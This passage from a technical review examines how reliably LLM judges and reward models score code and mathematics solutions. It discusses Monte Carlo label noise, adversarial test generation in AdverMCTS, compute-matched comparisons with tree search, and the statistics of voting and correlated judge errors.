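The control also tests the effect of the training pairs, not of the tree search that produced them. To build M-JudgeBench, Chen and colleagues sampled solutions from several models at five levels of randomness and sorted them by correctness and length, without a search. They could presumably have made 13,000 training pairs in the same way. Comparing pairs made by the two methods would show whether the tree search contributes anything.

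### Noise in labels from rollouts

If a problem has an answer key, a complete solution is easy to label by comparing its final answer with the key. Individual steps are harder to label. The common automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how many attempts reach the known answer. Developers use these labels to train process reward models, and OmegaPRM, the method Judge-MCTS builds on, estimates the value of steps this way.

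*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why these labels are noisy. The labels measure whether a particular model can reach the right answer from a step, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. The model may fail on a hard problem even after a correct step, and it may reach the right answer after a wrong step by noticing and fixing the error.

Under the usual rule, a step counts as correct if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that the step gets a positive label from k attempts is

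P(positive label) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

The method cannot distinguish a wrong step that the model sometimes repairs from a correct step that leaves a hard problem to solve, if the model succeeds equally often from both. If it succeeds one time in ten and makes eight attempts, either step has a 57% chance of a positive label. The wrong step is therefore mislabeled 57% of the time, and the correct step 43% of the time.

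*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows formally that a positive label is less likely to be false when more attempts succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) stresses that the labels also depend heavily on which model makes the attempts, so two models can label the same step differently.

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. They used four open models and eight attempts per step. Labels that placed the error too early occurred mostly on questions that the model rarely answered correctly. On questions it usually answered correctly, the labels were often close to the actual error but tended to come too late.

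They then changed the training to allow for this noise. A step's label became its success rate divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, up to a maximum of 1, and the steps just before a detected error received partial credit instead of a firm "correct". The resulting process reward model reached an F1 score of 59.1 on ProcessBench, up from 19.9. (F1 here combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on faultless ones.)

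Another remedy is to combine rollout estimates with the judgments of an LLM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the developers of the Qwen models, takes this approach, which reduces noise according to *R-PRM* (2025). Ding and colleagues tested several process reward models at picking the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. Two models trained only on rollout labels led to the right answer 68.7% and 69.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote. A Qwen model trained on both kinds of label reached 70.1%, but it also had more than five times as much training data, so the better labels may not explain the whole difference.

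The method is also expensive. Eight attempts at each step of a ten-step solution make 80 rollouts to label one training example.

### A code reward model built from a judge's opinions

Most code has no answer key, and reliable tests are hard to produce in bulk, so Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026) used an LLM judge to supply the reward in *CodeRM-NT*. A language model guides MCTS in generating code snippets, so a node is presumably a partly written program. The judge assigns rewards based on execution traces, which record what a program does at each point as it runs. The team then trained a separate reward model on the results.

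The finished reward model gives any new Python program a single score without repeating the search or running tests. It is meant for training code-writing models by reinforcement learning, which requires scoring very many programs.

The download page, *CodeRM-NT* by the user Rishubi, compares this with training on rewards from automatically written unit tests. The table shows the average score over six coding benchmarks.

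| Model in training | Rewards from unit tests | Rewards from CodeRM-NT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 |

The gains run from 0.1 to 1 point. The page describes CodeRM-NT as consistently better, which is true of the averages, but among the 30 individual results it was ahead in 19, behind in 8 and level in 3. These figures measure how well the trained models write code, not how often the judge's rewards were right, so they are only indirect evidence about the reliability of its verdicts. Still, they show that a reward built from a judge's opinions can do about as well as synthetic unit tests.

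### Searching for inputs that break a program

Search can also produce test cases. In MCTS-Judge, GPT-4o writes the tests without seeing the program, and its prompt discourages extreme cases. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses one search to write code and another to look for inputs that expose faults in that code.

They first measured how much weak tests limited the search. An ordinary tree search with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 43.4% of 300 APPS problems when guided by up to five public tests per problem. The same search solved 55.3% when guided by the complete hidden test suite. On TACO, another set of programming problems, the full suite raised the share solved from 31.0% to 43.7%. The search was often producing correct programs already, but five tests weren't enough to identify them.

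In the first tree, a node is a sequence of thoughts about how to solve the problem. The model writes a program from each new node, and the reward is the share of public tests that the program passes, minus a penalty if it fails a test found by the other search. Programs that pass every test so far enter a shared pool.

In the second tree, which Li and colleagues call the attacker, each node is an idea for a test, such as trying an input of size zero. The model reads the programs in the pool and writes several inputs that follow the idea. The system runs the programs on these inputs, keeps the input that produces the most disagreement among their outputs, and uses that disagreement as the reward. If two programs print different answers for a valid input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But if all the programs make the same mistake, the reward is zero.

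Because disagreement doesn't show which output is right, the language model reads the problem and the competing outputs, and either names the correct one or discards the test. The accepted tests then filter later programs and help choose the final one.

With 16 rollouts, the complete system solved 49.7% of the APPS problems and 38.0% of the TACO problems. The improvement was about half of what the hidden tests would have brought.

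#### How well the tests separate good programs from bad

Li and colleagues also evaluated the tests separately, using programs that had passed all the public tests. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Failed a generated test | Passed them all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs | 165 | 126 | 291 |
| Correct programs | 44 | 229 | 273 |

The tests caught 165 of 291 faulty programs, a recall of 56.7%. Of the 209 programs that failed the tests, 165 were faulty, a precision of 78.95%. The tests wrongly rejected 44 of 273 correct programs, a false-positive rate of 16.1%.

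Of the 355 programs that passed the generated tests, 126 were still faulty. Passing therefore lowered the chance of a hidden fault from 52% to 35%, which is helpful but far from an assurance of correctness.

Precision also depends on how many programs are faulty. With a much stronger code model, only one program in ten could have a hidden fault. If the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would then fall to about 28%, and most rejections would be mistakes.

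#### Does the attacker need a tree?

Unlike the studies of scoring rules and training pairs, this study compares the search with simpler ways of generating the same output. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| How the attacker works | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| Search without seeing the programs | 46.0 | 34.7 |
| Best of several independent attempts | 45.7 | 34.0 |
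| Tree with branches chosen at random | 43.7 | 32.3 |

The full search beat independent attempts by four points on both benchmarks, or 12 problems out of 300. Li and colleagues describe independent attempts as lighter, so that method may have used less computation. A tree search that picks branches at random is a closer comparison, because it differs from the full search only in how it picks them. It scored about six points lower than the full search and hardly better than using no attacker at all. This is fairly good evidence that past rewards helped to direct the search, although a difference of four to six points on 300 problems is not precise.

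Access to the programs added more than three points, so tests aimed at a particular program's weaknesses evidently find more errors than tests written from the problem statement alone, as MCTS-Judge's are.

Raising the attacker's budget from one rollout per round to two increased the share of competition-level APPS problems solved from 31% to 36%, but with three or four rollouts the results levelled off or fell. Li and colleagues suspect that longer searches find inputs that cause disagreement because they are barely valid, not because they expose a real fault.

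AdverMCTS runs both searches anew for each problem, so checking a single program takes considerable computation. But a course that sets the same exercise every year could store the tests and run each new submission against them, with no further calls to a language model. Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of reuse, and tests designed for one group of programs may miss mistakes in another.

### Where the reward gets its information

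These searches differ less in how they grow a tree than in what they know about the right answer.

| Search | Information from outside the judge | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | Human marks on 200 samples | The markers may be inconsistent, or the samples unrepresentative |
| Judge-MCTS | Known answers to the training problems | A right answer can follow from invalid steps |
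| CodeRM-NT | A record of what the program did | The judge may misunderstand what it should have done |
| AdverMCTS attacker | Outputs of several programs | All the programs may be wrong, or the arbiter may choose wrongly |
| MCTS-Judge | Expected outputs written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o may misread the problem, or the base model may mistrace the code |

Human marks and answer keys can contradict the judge even when it is confident and consistent. If the judge checks its own verdict, it may repeat the mistake that led to it. Running a program partly protects against this because it shows what the program actually outputs, but someone still has to decide whether that output is right.

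AdverMCTS directly measures how much this decision matters. Li and colleagues replaced the arbiter with a majority vote among the programs in the pool and checked the resulting tests on TACO against known correct solutions. The arbiter's tests were valid 79.9% of the time, but those from the majority vote only 37.9%, because most of the programs often agreed on a wrong output. With the vote, the test inputs still came from the same kind of search, but so many expected outputs were wrong that the system solved 43.7% of the APPS problems, about the same as a search with no attacker.

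## Experiments with simpler ways to spend the same computation

Tree search is justified only if it outperforms simpler methods that use the same amount of computation, so outperforming a quick yes-or-no verdict is weak evidence for it. By the estimates above, one MCTS-Judge verdict takes between 60 and 480 calls to the base model. Sixty calls are enough for 30 CodeJudge verdicts on the same program, but the MCTS-Judge ablation does not compare the search with that alternative.

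Researchers have set up this kind of test for models that solve problems. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compares methods on mathematics problems, including MCTS, repeated independent attempts, and repeated revision of one answer. It stops each method once it has generated 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens across its whole search. Testing several limits makes sense because *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that more search effort does not always raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues want a standard way of reporting computation so that readers can compare it along with accuracy.

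None of the studies of judges below compares its method with MCTS given the same amount of computation. They test the simpler methods on different tasks and with different models, so they can show which methods are strong enough to include in such a comparison, but not which would perform best.

### Longer reasoning

The easiest alternative to build is a single call to a reasoning model. *CodeJudgeBench* tests this on 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to a competition programming problem. The judge must pick the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program, or the correct test case. The labels come from the problems' own tests, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the 26 judges.

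| Judge | Reasoning model | Choosing a program | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught-70B (trained as a judge) | no | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.9 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 82.1 |

All nine judges without reasoning training averaged below 60%, and all 17 reasoning models averaged above 62%. Some of this gap comes from newer and better models. But the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size and from the same model family.

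The prompt for general models told each one to solve the problem first and use its own solution as a reference. The weaker judges could therefore write out their work too, so having room to write does not explain the difference. Further training as a judge didn't help R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The resulting model, RM-R1-32B, averaged 62.6%, five points less than the original.

These scores are for pairs, while MCTS-Judge gives a verdict on one program at a time, which is harder. When QwQ-32B scored each program separately from 1 to 5, it gave both programs in a pair the same score 46.6% of the time. It scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.3%. Breaking the ties by coin toss would give about 69% accuracy, against 76.9% for direct comparison. This may partly explain why QwQ-32B did so poorly in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where it judged about 60%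 of APPS programs correctly.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on only 62% of the hard pairs of programs, compared with 99% of the easy ones. The low score partly reflects how the hard pairs were chosen, since a pair counted as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was surely too weak to be one of those judges, was right on only 44% of the hard pairs, so judges of different strength apparently mistake some of the same wrong programs for correct ones.

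A cleaner test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two open models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B. The benchmark has 842 instructions, each with several requirements, such as a word limit or a required format, and about seven responses per instruction. People checked most of the responses against each requirement, and scripts checked the rest. The judge ranks the responses either by checking each one against the list of requirements or by comparing whole responses in pairs. The table shows how well that ranking agrees with the human one, measured by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

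| | GLM-4.6, by requirement | GLM-4.6, whole responses | Qwen-3-32B, by requirement | Qwen-3-32B, whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning on, one verdict | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
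| Majority of 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Switching reasoning off worsened both models' results in both formats. The effect was largest when GLM-4.6 checked individual requirements, where the correlation fell by a third.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, check medical and scientific answers against rubrics. The judges wrote a short critique before the verdict in some runs, wrote it after the verdict in others, and gave only a verdict in the rest. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, measured against labels chosen by a vote of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Each check in MCTS-Judge puts the analysis first, so a small base model may have the same problem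 there.

### Repeated verdicts

Repeated verdicts help only if they sometimes differ. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) note in *Bias in the Loop* that judges of code can contradict themselves on the same case and that small edits to a prompt can swing the outcome. Voting should average out some of that noise.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, adding votes helped only up to a point. Five votes raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 when it checked requirements one by one. Seven votes gave no further gain, and nine did slightly worse, though the difference is too small to mean much. Qwen-3-32B gained only 0.013 from voting on requirements, all of it within the first three votes.

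Switching on reasoning helped GLM-4.6 more than twice as much as taking five votes did. The experiment doesn't show which is the better use of tokens, because Wen and colleagues do not report how many tokens each verdict took. A long chain of reasoning may take as many tokens as a dozen short verdicts, and they did not test a large number of votes without reasoning.

Choosing a better model helped more than voting. GPT-5-mini reached 0.519 with one verdict per requirement, which was higher than GLM-4.6 reached with any number of votes. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, and human annotators reached 0.755.

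A developer with many items to score can also collect fewer verdicts on clear cases and more on unclear ones. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) describes ROBIN-HOOD, a method that first samples every item equally and then gives more verdicts to the items whose scores vary most. It reached a maximum error of about 0.3 with about 50,000 queries, while equal sampling needed 100,000. Like UCT, it uses early results to decide where to sample next, but it needs no tree. It can also miss errors that the judge makes consistently, as a cascade can.

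### Sampling the criteria as well as the verdict

If a judge uses the same criteria in every attempt, it may overlook the same thing every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge to vary its criteria. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, reads a question and one or more responses, writes the principles that matter for that question, writes a critique based on them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. To use more computation, the system runs this process repeatedly in parallel, shuffling the responses each time, and adds up each response's scores.

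Some attempts start from poor principles or contain a bad critique, so a second model, called a meta reward model, rates every attempt. It learned from examples with known answers to predict whether an attempt judged correctly. The system discards the lower-rated half and adds up the scores from the rest.

The table gives the average score over four benchmarks, mostly the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred the better response. The plain judge starts from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B.

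| Method | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, every attempt counts | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, with the filter | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The table's 3.1-point gain from one attempt to 32 overstates the benefit of more attempts, because its single attempt includes the randomness that makes the attempts differ. When the model instead takes the most likely next token each time, one attempt scores 69.9. Compared with that, 32 attempts add 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it, so more than half of the improvement comes from the filter.

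The judge's criteria also affect its accuracy. Without writing principles, the model scored 67.5 in one pass and 68.0 with eight attempts, so voting alone added only half a point. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. A developer can select principles that way only when the right answers are known. Meng and Mao's tree search needed human marks for the same reason.

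Liu and colleagues also tested how many attempts to keep. Using only the highest-rated of the 32 gave a score of 71.5, while keeping 8 gave 72.7 and keeping 16 gave 72.8. MCTS-Judge takes its final verdict from a single trajectory. If the same pattern holds there, a vote among its better trajectories would be more accurate and would take no extra computation, because the search has already produced them.

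The gains were smaller on tasks with objectively right or wrong answers. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of such tasks, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8 in one pass, 60.4 with 32 attempts and 63.2 with 32 attempts and the filter. A model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base to output only a number, without a critique, scored 66.7 in one pass. For mathematics and code, using a different kind of judge therefore helped more than varying the criteria 32 times.

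Long reasoning did not do well in this study either. On 300 examples from RewardBench, which covers chat as well as reasoning, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored below a 236-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had only partly trained with their method. This doesn't contradict *CodeJudgeBench*, where every pair depends on working out whether a program or a test is correct, whereas choosing the better of two friendly replies takes less reasoning.

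### One question at a time

MCTS-Judge assumes that a model judges better when it answers narrow questions separately. The strongest support comes from a November 2026 paper by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They asked judges whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, showing the rule first alone and then as part of a larger set.

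In one case, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can take melatonin. The chatbot replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't encourage the parent to contact a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of that rule or any other when it checked all 57 at once. This inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set.

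Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably fix this, but training it further and rewriting the rules more clearly both helped. A developer therefore can't count on one long prompt with a careful checklist to provide the benefit of separate checks.

Liao and colleagues measure whether two verdicts agree, not which one is right. A judge that sees only one rule may find fault too readily. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by comparing one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. With it, Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met, particularly those early and midway through the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The correct labels came from larger language models, not people, so the test could miss any leniency or strictness those models share with the judges.

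Wen and colleagues found that checking each requirement separately was also better than comparing whole responses, even when the comparisons used more computation. One pass over the requirements gave GLM-4.6 a correlation of 0.422, while five votes on every pair of responses gave 0.302. With about seven responses and five requirements per instruction, the first method needs about 38 checks and the second about 110 comparisons. But people had corrected the list of requirements beforehand, and a judge that has to make its own list may miss some.

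These results support the separate subtasks in MCTS-Judge, but they give less support to the way the system combines them. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, a single broken rule counts as a violation, whereas MCTS-Judge takes a majority vote. If only one of nine checks can detect a fault, the vote is eight to one in favour of the faulty program.

If any single objection were enough to reject a program, the judge would also reject many correct programs. With nine independent checks that each wrongly object to 5% of correct programs, it would reject 37% of them. The complaints about error handling in CodeJudge's mistakes suggest that such false objections are common. Unlike a check on general quality, a check with a clear right answer, such as whether the program returns 3 on a given input, can safely reject a program on its own. This doesn't require a tree, since the judge can run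 every check once and combine the results with a sensible rule.

### Judges as guides

The experiments so far concern the accuracy of the final verdict, but a tree search also depends on intermediate judgments to decide which branches to explore further. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges can guide another model as it writes an answer. Their benchmark, JETTS, combines ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight models that solve mathematics problems, write code or follow instructions.

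In the first task, the judge picks the best of ten finished answers. The second is beam search, in which the generating model writes ten candidate first steps, the judge keeps five, the model continues each in two ways, and the judge chooses again. Zhou and colleagues measure the benefit as

h = (p_judge − p_first) / (p_best − p_first)

Here p_judge is the score of the answers the judge selected, p_first is the score of the model's most likely answer, and p_best is the score of a perfect selection. If the model's most likely answer is right on 60% of problems, and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%, an h of 0.177 means the judge's selections are right on about 63.5%.

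| | Ten finished answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The two best judges beat the reward models at ranking finished answers, but they needed far more computation. Each judge had 70 billion parameters and compared every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers. The reward models had at most 27 billion parameters and scored each answer once. The judges could also score answers one at a time, but then they gave so many answers top marks that the choice among those was often arbitrary.

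In beam search, a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters performed best, although each judge repeated its comparisons at up to ten levels. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unfinished answers are too unlike the smaller judges' training data. They also tried letting the model finish each partial answer before the judge evaluated it, much like the simulation phase of MCTS. This helped seven of the ten judges on mathematics and five on code. MCTS-Judge gives its reward only at the end of a trajectory, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging unfinished work.

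On two sets of mathematics problems, taking the model's most frequent final answer, without a judge, did as well as or better than using one in most cases, and no judge beat it reliably. For code, most judges made results worse when they picked among finished programs, and larger judges were no more helpful than small ones. After up to nine rounds of revision based on a judge's written comments, no judge produced better results on average than the simpler options, partly because the comments often concerned style and missed real errors.

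Zhang and colleagues got much better results in September 2026. They used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to guide two small models that answered 200 science and 200 medical questions.

- When the judge chose the best of four answers, the average score rose by 7.8 points over a single answer, and with 40 answers it rose by 17.2.
- One round of revision after feedback from the judge raised the score in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points.
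- Beam search had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 on the science questions when it simply answered them. With beam search it scored between 40.5 and 54.8, depending on the judge and the budget. On the medical questions, the largest budget raised its score from 52.2 to as much as 66.0.

The judges here could read the rubric that the final grader would use, unlike those in JETTS. The model writing the answers never saw the rubric. Choosing among 40 answers with a rubric is much easier than deciding which of ten programs works, and a judge without one probably couldn't repeat these gains. In this study too, the methods that judged complete answers were the reliable ones. Every beam search improved with a larger budget, but on the science questions none of the six beam searches with Llama-3.1-8B scored as high as the model's plain answer.

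### Generated tests and direct verdicts on code

A finished program offers a safer use for the computation than unfinished work, because a system can test it.

A model can check a program by predicting directly whether it is correct or by writing unit tests for it. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, compares the two methods and finds that combining them works consistently better than using either alone. This is the closest evidence on whether MCTS-Judge needs its tree search, since MCTS-Judge also combines a model's judgment of the code with the results of generated tests. Combining the two apparently corrects some of the errors of each, even without search.

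The workshop paper also reports that tests were more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them in sequence, with the earlier tests in its context, than when it wrote them independently. MCTS-Judge already uses the sequential method, since GPT-4o writes its five tests in a single call. Sampling the tests separately in parallel would be faster but would probably produce more duplicates.

A stronger model helps here as well. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that reasoning models write significantly better test cases, and that using more test cases makes verification more accurate. If a system runs the program instead of simulating its execution, extra tests don't add tracing errors.

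Asking the judge to write tests is not enough by itself. Moon et al. (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on code in five programming languages and found that superficial features could unfairly raise or lower their scores, even when the prompt told them to generate test cases before scoring. The published version of *CodeJudgeBench* also reports that renamed variables and misleading comments change verdicts. The judge learns something new about a program from a test only when the program is run on that test or traced correctly.

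## Statistical limits on what more judging can achieve

Most ways of using more computation on a verdict repeat the whole verdict, one check or one simulated run. Repetition corrects random errors, which a judge makes on only some attempts, but not systematic errors, which recur on nearly every attempt because something in the model, the prompt or the test cases causes them.

### The arithmetic of voting

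Nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, give a correct majority about 90% of the time. The calculation adds up the chances that five, six, seven, eight or all nine are right:

P = Σ C(9, j) · 0.7^j · 0.3^(9−j) for j = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.901

C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick which j judges are right. A majority vote of three such judges would be right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 would be right 98% of the time. This is the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

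An accuracy of 70% can describe different judges, however. One judge may have a 70% chance of being right about any program. Another may always be right about 70% of programs and always wrong about the rest. Nine votes would raise accuracy to 90% for the judge with random errors and leave it at 70% for the judge with systematic ones.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of attempts for 80 programs out of 100, and on only 30% of attempts for the other 20. A single verdict is right 62% of the time. A majority vote over nine verdicts is right 74% of the time, but adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 80%, because the judge is usually wrong on the other 20 programs.

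### Bias and variance when models judge their own solutions

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a judge's error remains as computation increases. In their main experiments, a model writes 128 solutions to a problem and then scores each one from 1 to 10, usually several times. The system returns the solution with the highest average score.

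For each pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, let p be the probability that the incorrect one ends up with at least as high a score. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

If p is the probability that the judge gets a pair wrong, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09. When p is 0.5, both are 0.25.

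The same formula works for verdicts if p is the chance of a wrong verdict on a given program. For the 100 programs above, it gives these averages in per cent.

| Votes per program | Wrong verdicts | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 25.9 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Voting removes the variance, so the wrong verdicts that remain are all due to bias. The bias column changes because voting pushes p towards 0 on programs where the judge is usually right and towards 1 on the others. In this example the two effects cancel out at first, but in the experiments bias usually fell slightly before levelling off.

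Buvanesh and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2025), 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym. They ran each scoring procedure 20 times to estimate p for every pair. Their own procedure, SCORPIO, splits the solutions into random groups of four, scores each group in one call, and repeats this with new groups.

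Going from 10 to 20 rounds of SCORPIO cut the variance by 19–28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the remaining error. Buvanesh and colleagues extended the curves and estimate that bias would make up 91–99% with unlimited rounds. That estimate depends on the curve they fitted, but the measurements at 20 rounds already show that most of the remaining error is bias.

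On average, the accuracy of the chosen solution levelled off 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was right. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs for software agents. The accuracy of its choices among them also levelled off, about nine points below that of perfect choices.

#### Random pairs against a tournament

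One of the rival procedures, V1, runs a tournament that repeatedly compares solutions with similar scores. This seems a sensible use of calls, since there is little point in comparing a leading solution with a hopeless one. UCT sends more rollouts to promising branches for a similar reason.

To isolate the effect of pairing, Buvanesh and colleagues compared the tournament with random pairing at the same budget, using GPT-OSS-20B and two solutions per call. Random pairing reduced variance faster than the tournament on both mathematics and code. The tournament had less bias on code but more on mathematics. At larger budgets, random pairing's total error was similar to or lower than the tournament's. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that close comparisons are harder, so the judge answers them less consistently.

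This is a reason not to assume that a clever allocation of calls beats a random one, but it doesn't test UCT. AdverMCTS searches for inputs that break programs, and picking branches at random made its results clearly worse. Its reward came from running the programs, so the early results were probably a better guide than a judge's scores are.

### How many votes a panel is worth

If one model's errors are systematic, an obvious remedy is to ask several different models. This helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Let φ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average of k votes then varies as much as the average of this many independent ones:

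effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or street tend to give similar answers. It measures how much information the votes hold, but doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

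Doubling the panel to 18 judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 2.35, whereas keeping nine judges and halving the correlation would raise it to about 3.5.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares the simulated and actual accuracies, in per cent. MNLI is the main test, and SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers.

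| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel of nine judges never clearly beat its best member, although a user needs labelled data to know which member that is. On MNLI, all nine were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even when all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

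Apart from one unstable method, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when Kohli used correct labels to set the weights. Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. A more serious limit is that programs appear only in the RewardBench pairs, mixed with other kinds of answer, and Kohli notes that the correlation may be different for code review.

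Rao and Callison-Burch found similar overlap in rubric judgments. They tested Decider, a decision model, in addition to JEV. The three language models repeated Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

#### Repeated votes from one model

Errors correlate even more strongly among votes from a single model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Errors in the repeated verdicts correlated at 0.944–0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664–0.706 for MiniMax models. The table shows the value of nine votes at each level of correlation.

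| Source of the nine votes | Error correlation | Effective votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 9 | none |
| Kohli's panel | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| One MiniMax model | 0.664–0.706 | 1.35–1.43 | 1.42–1.51 |
| One Qwen3 model | 0.944–0.972 | 1.03–1.05 | 1.03–1.06 |

The panel and the single models judged different items, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the accuracy figures are consistent with the low values. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The four extra votes produced a net gain of eight correct verdicts out of 419.

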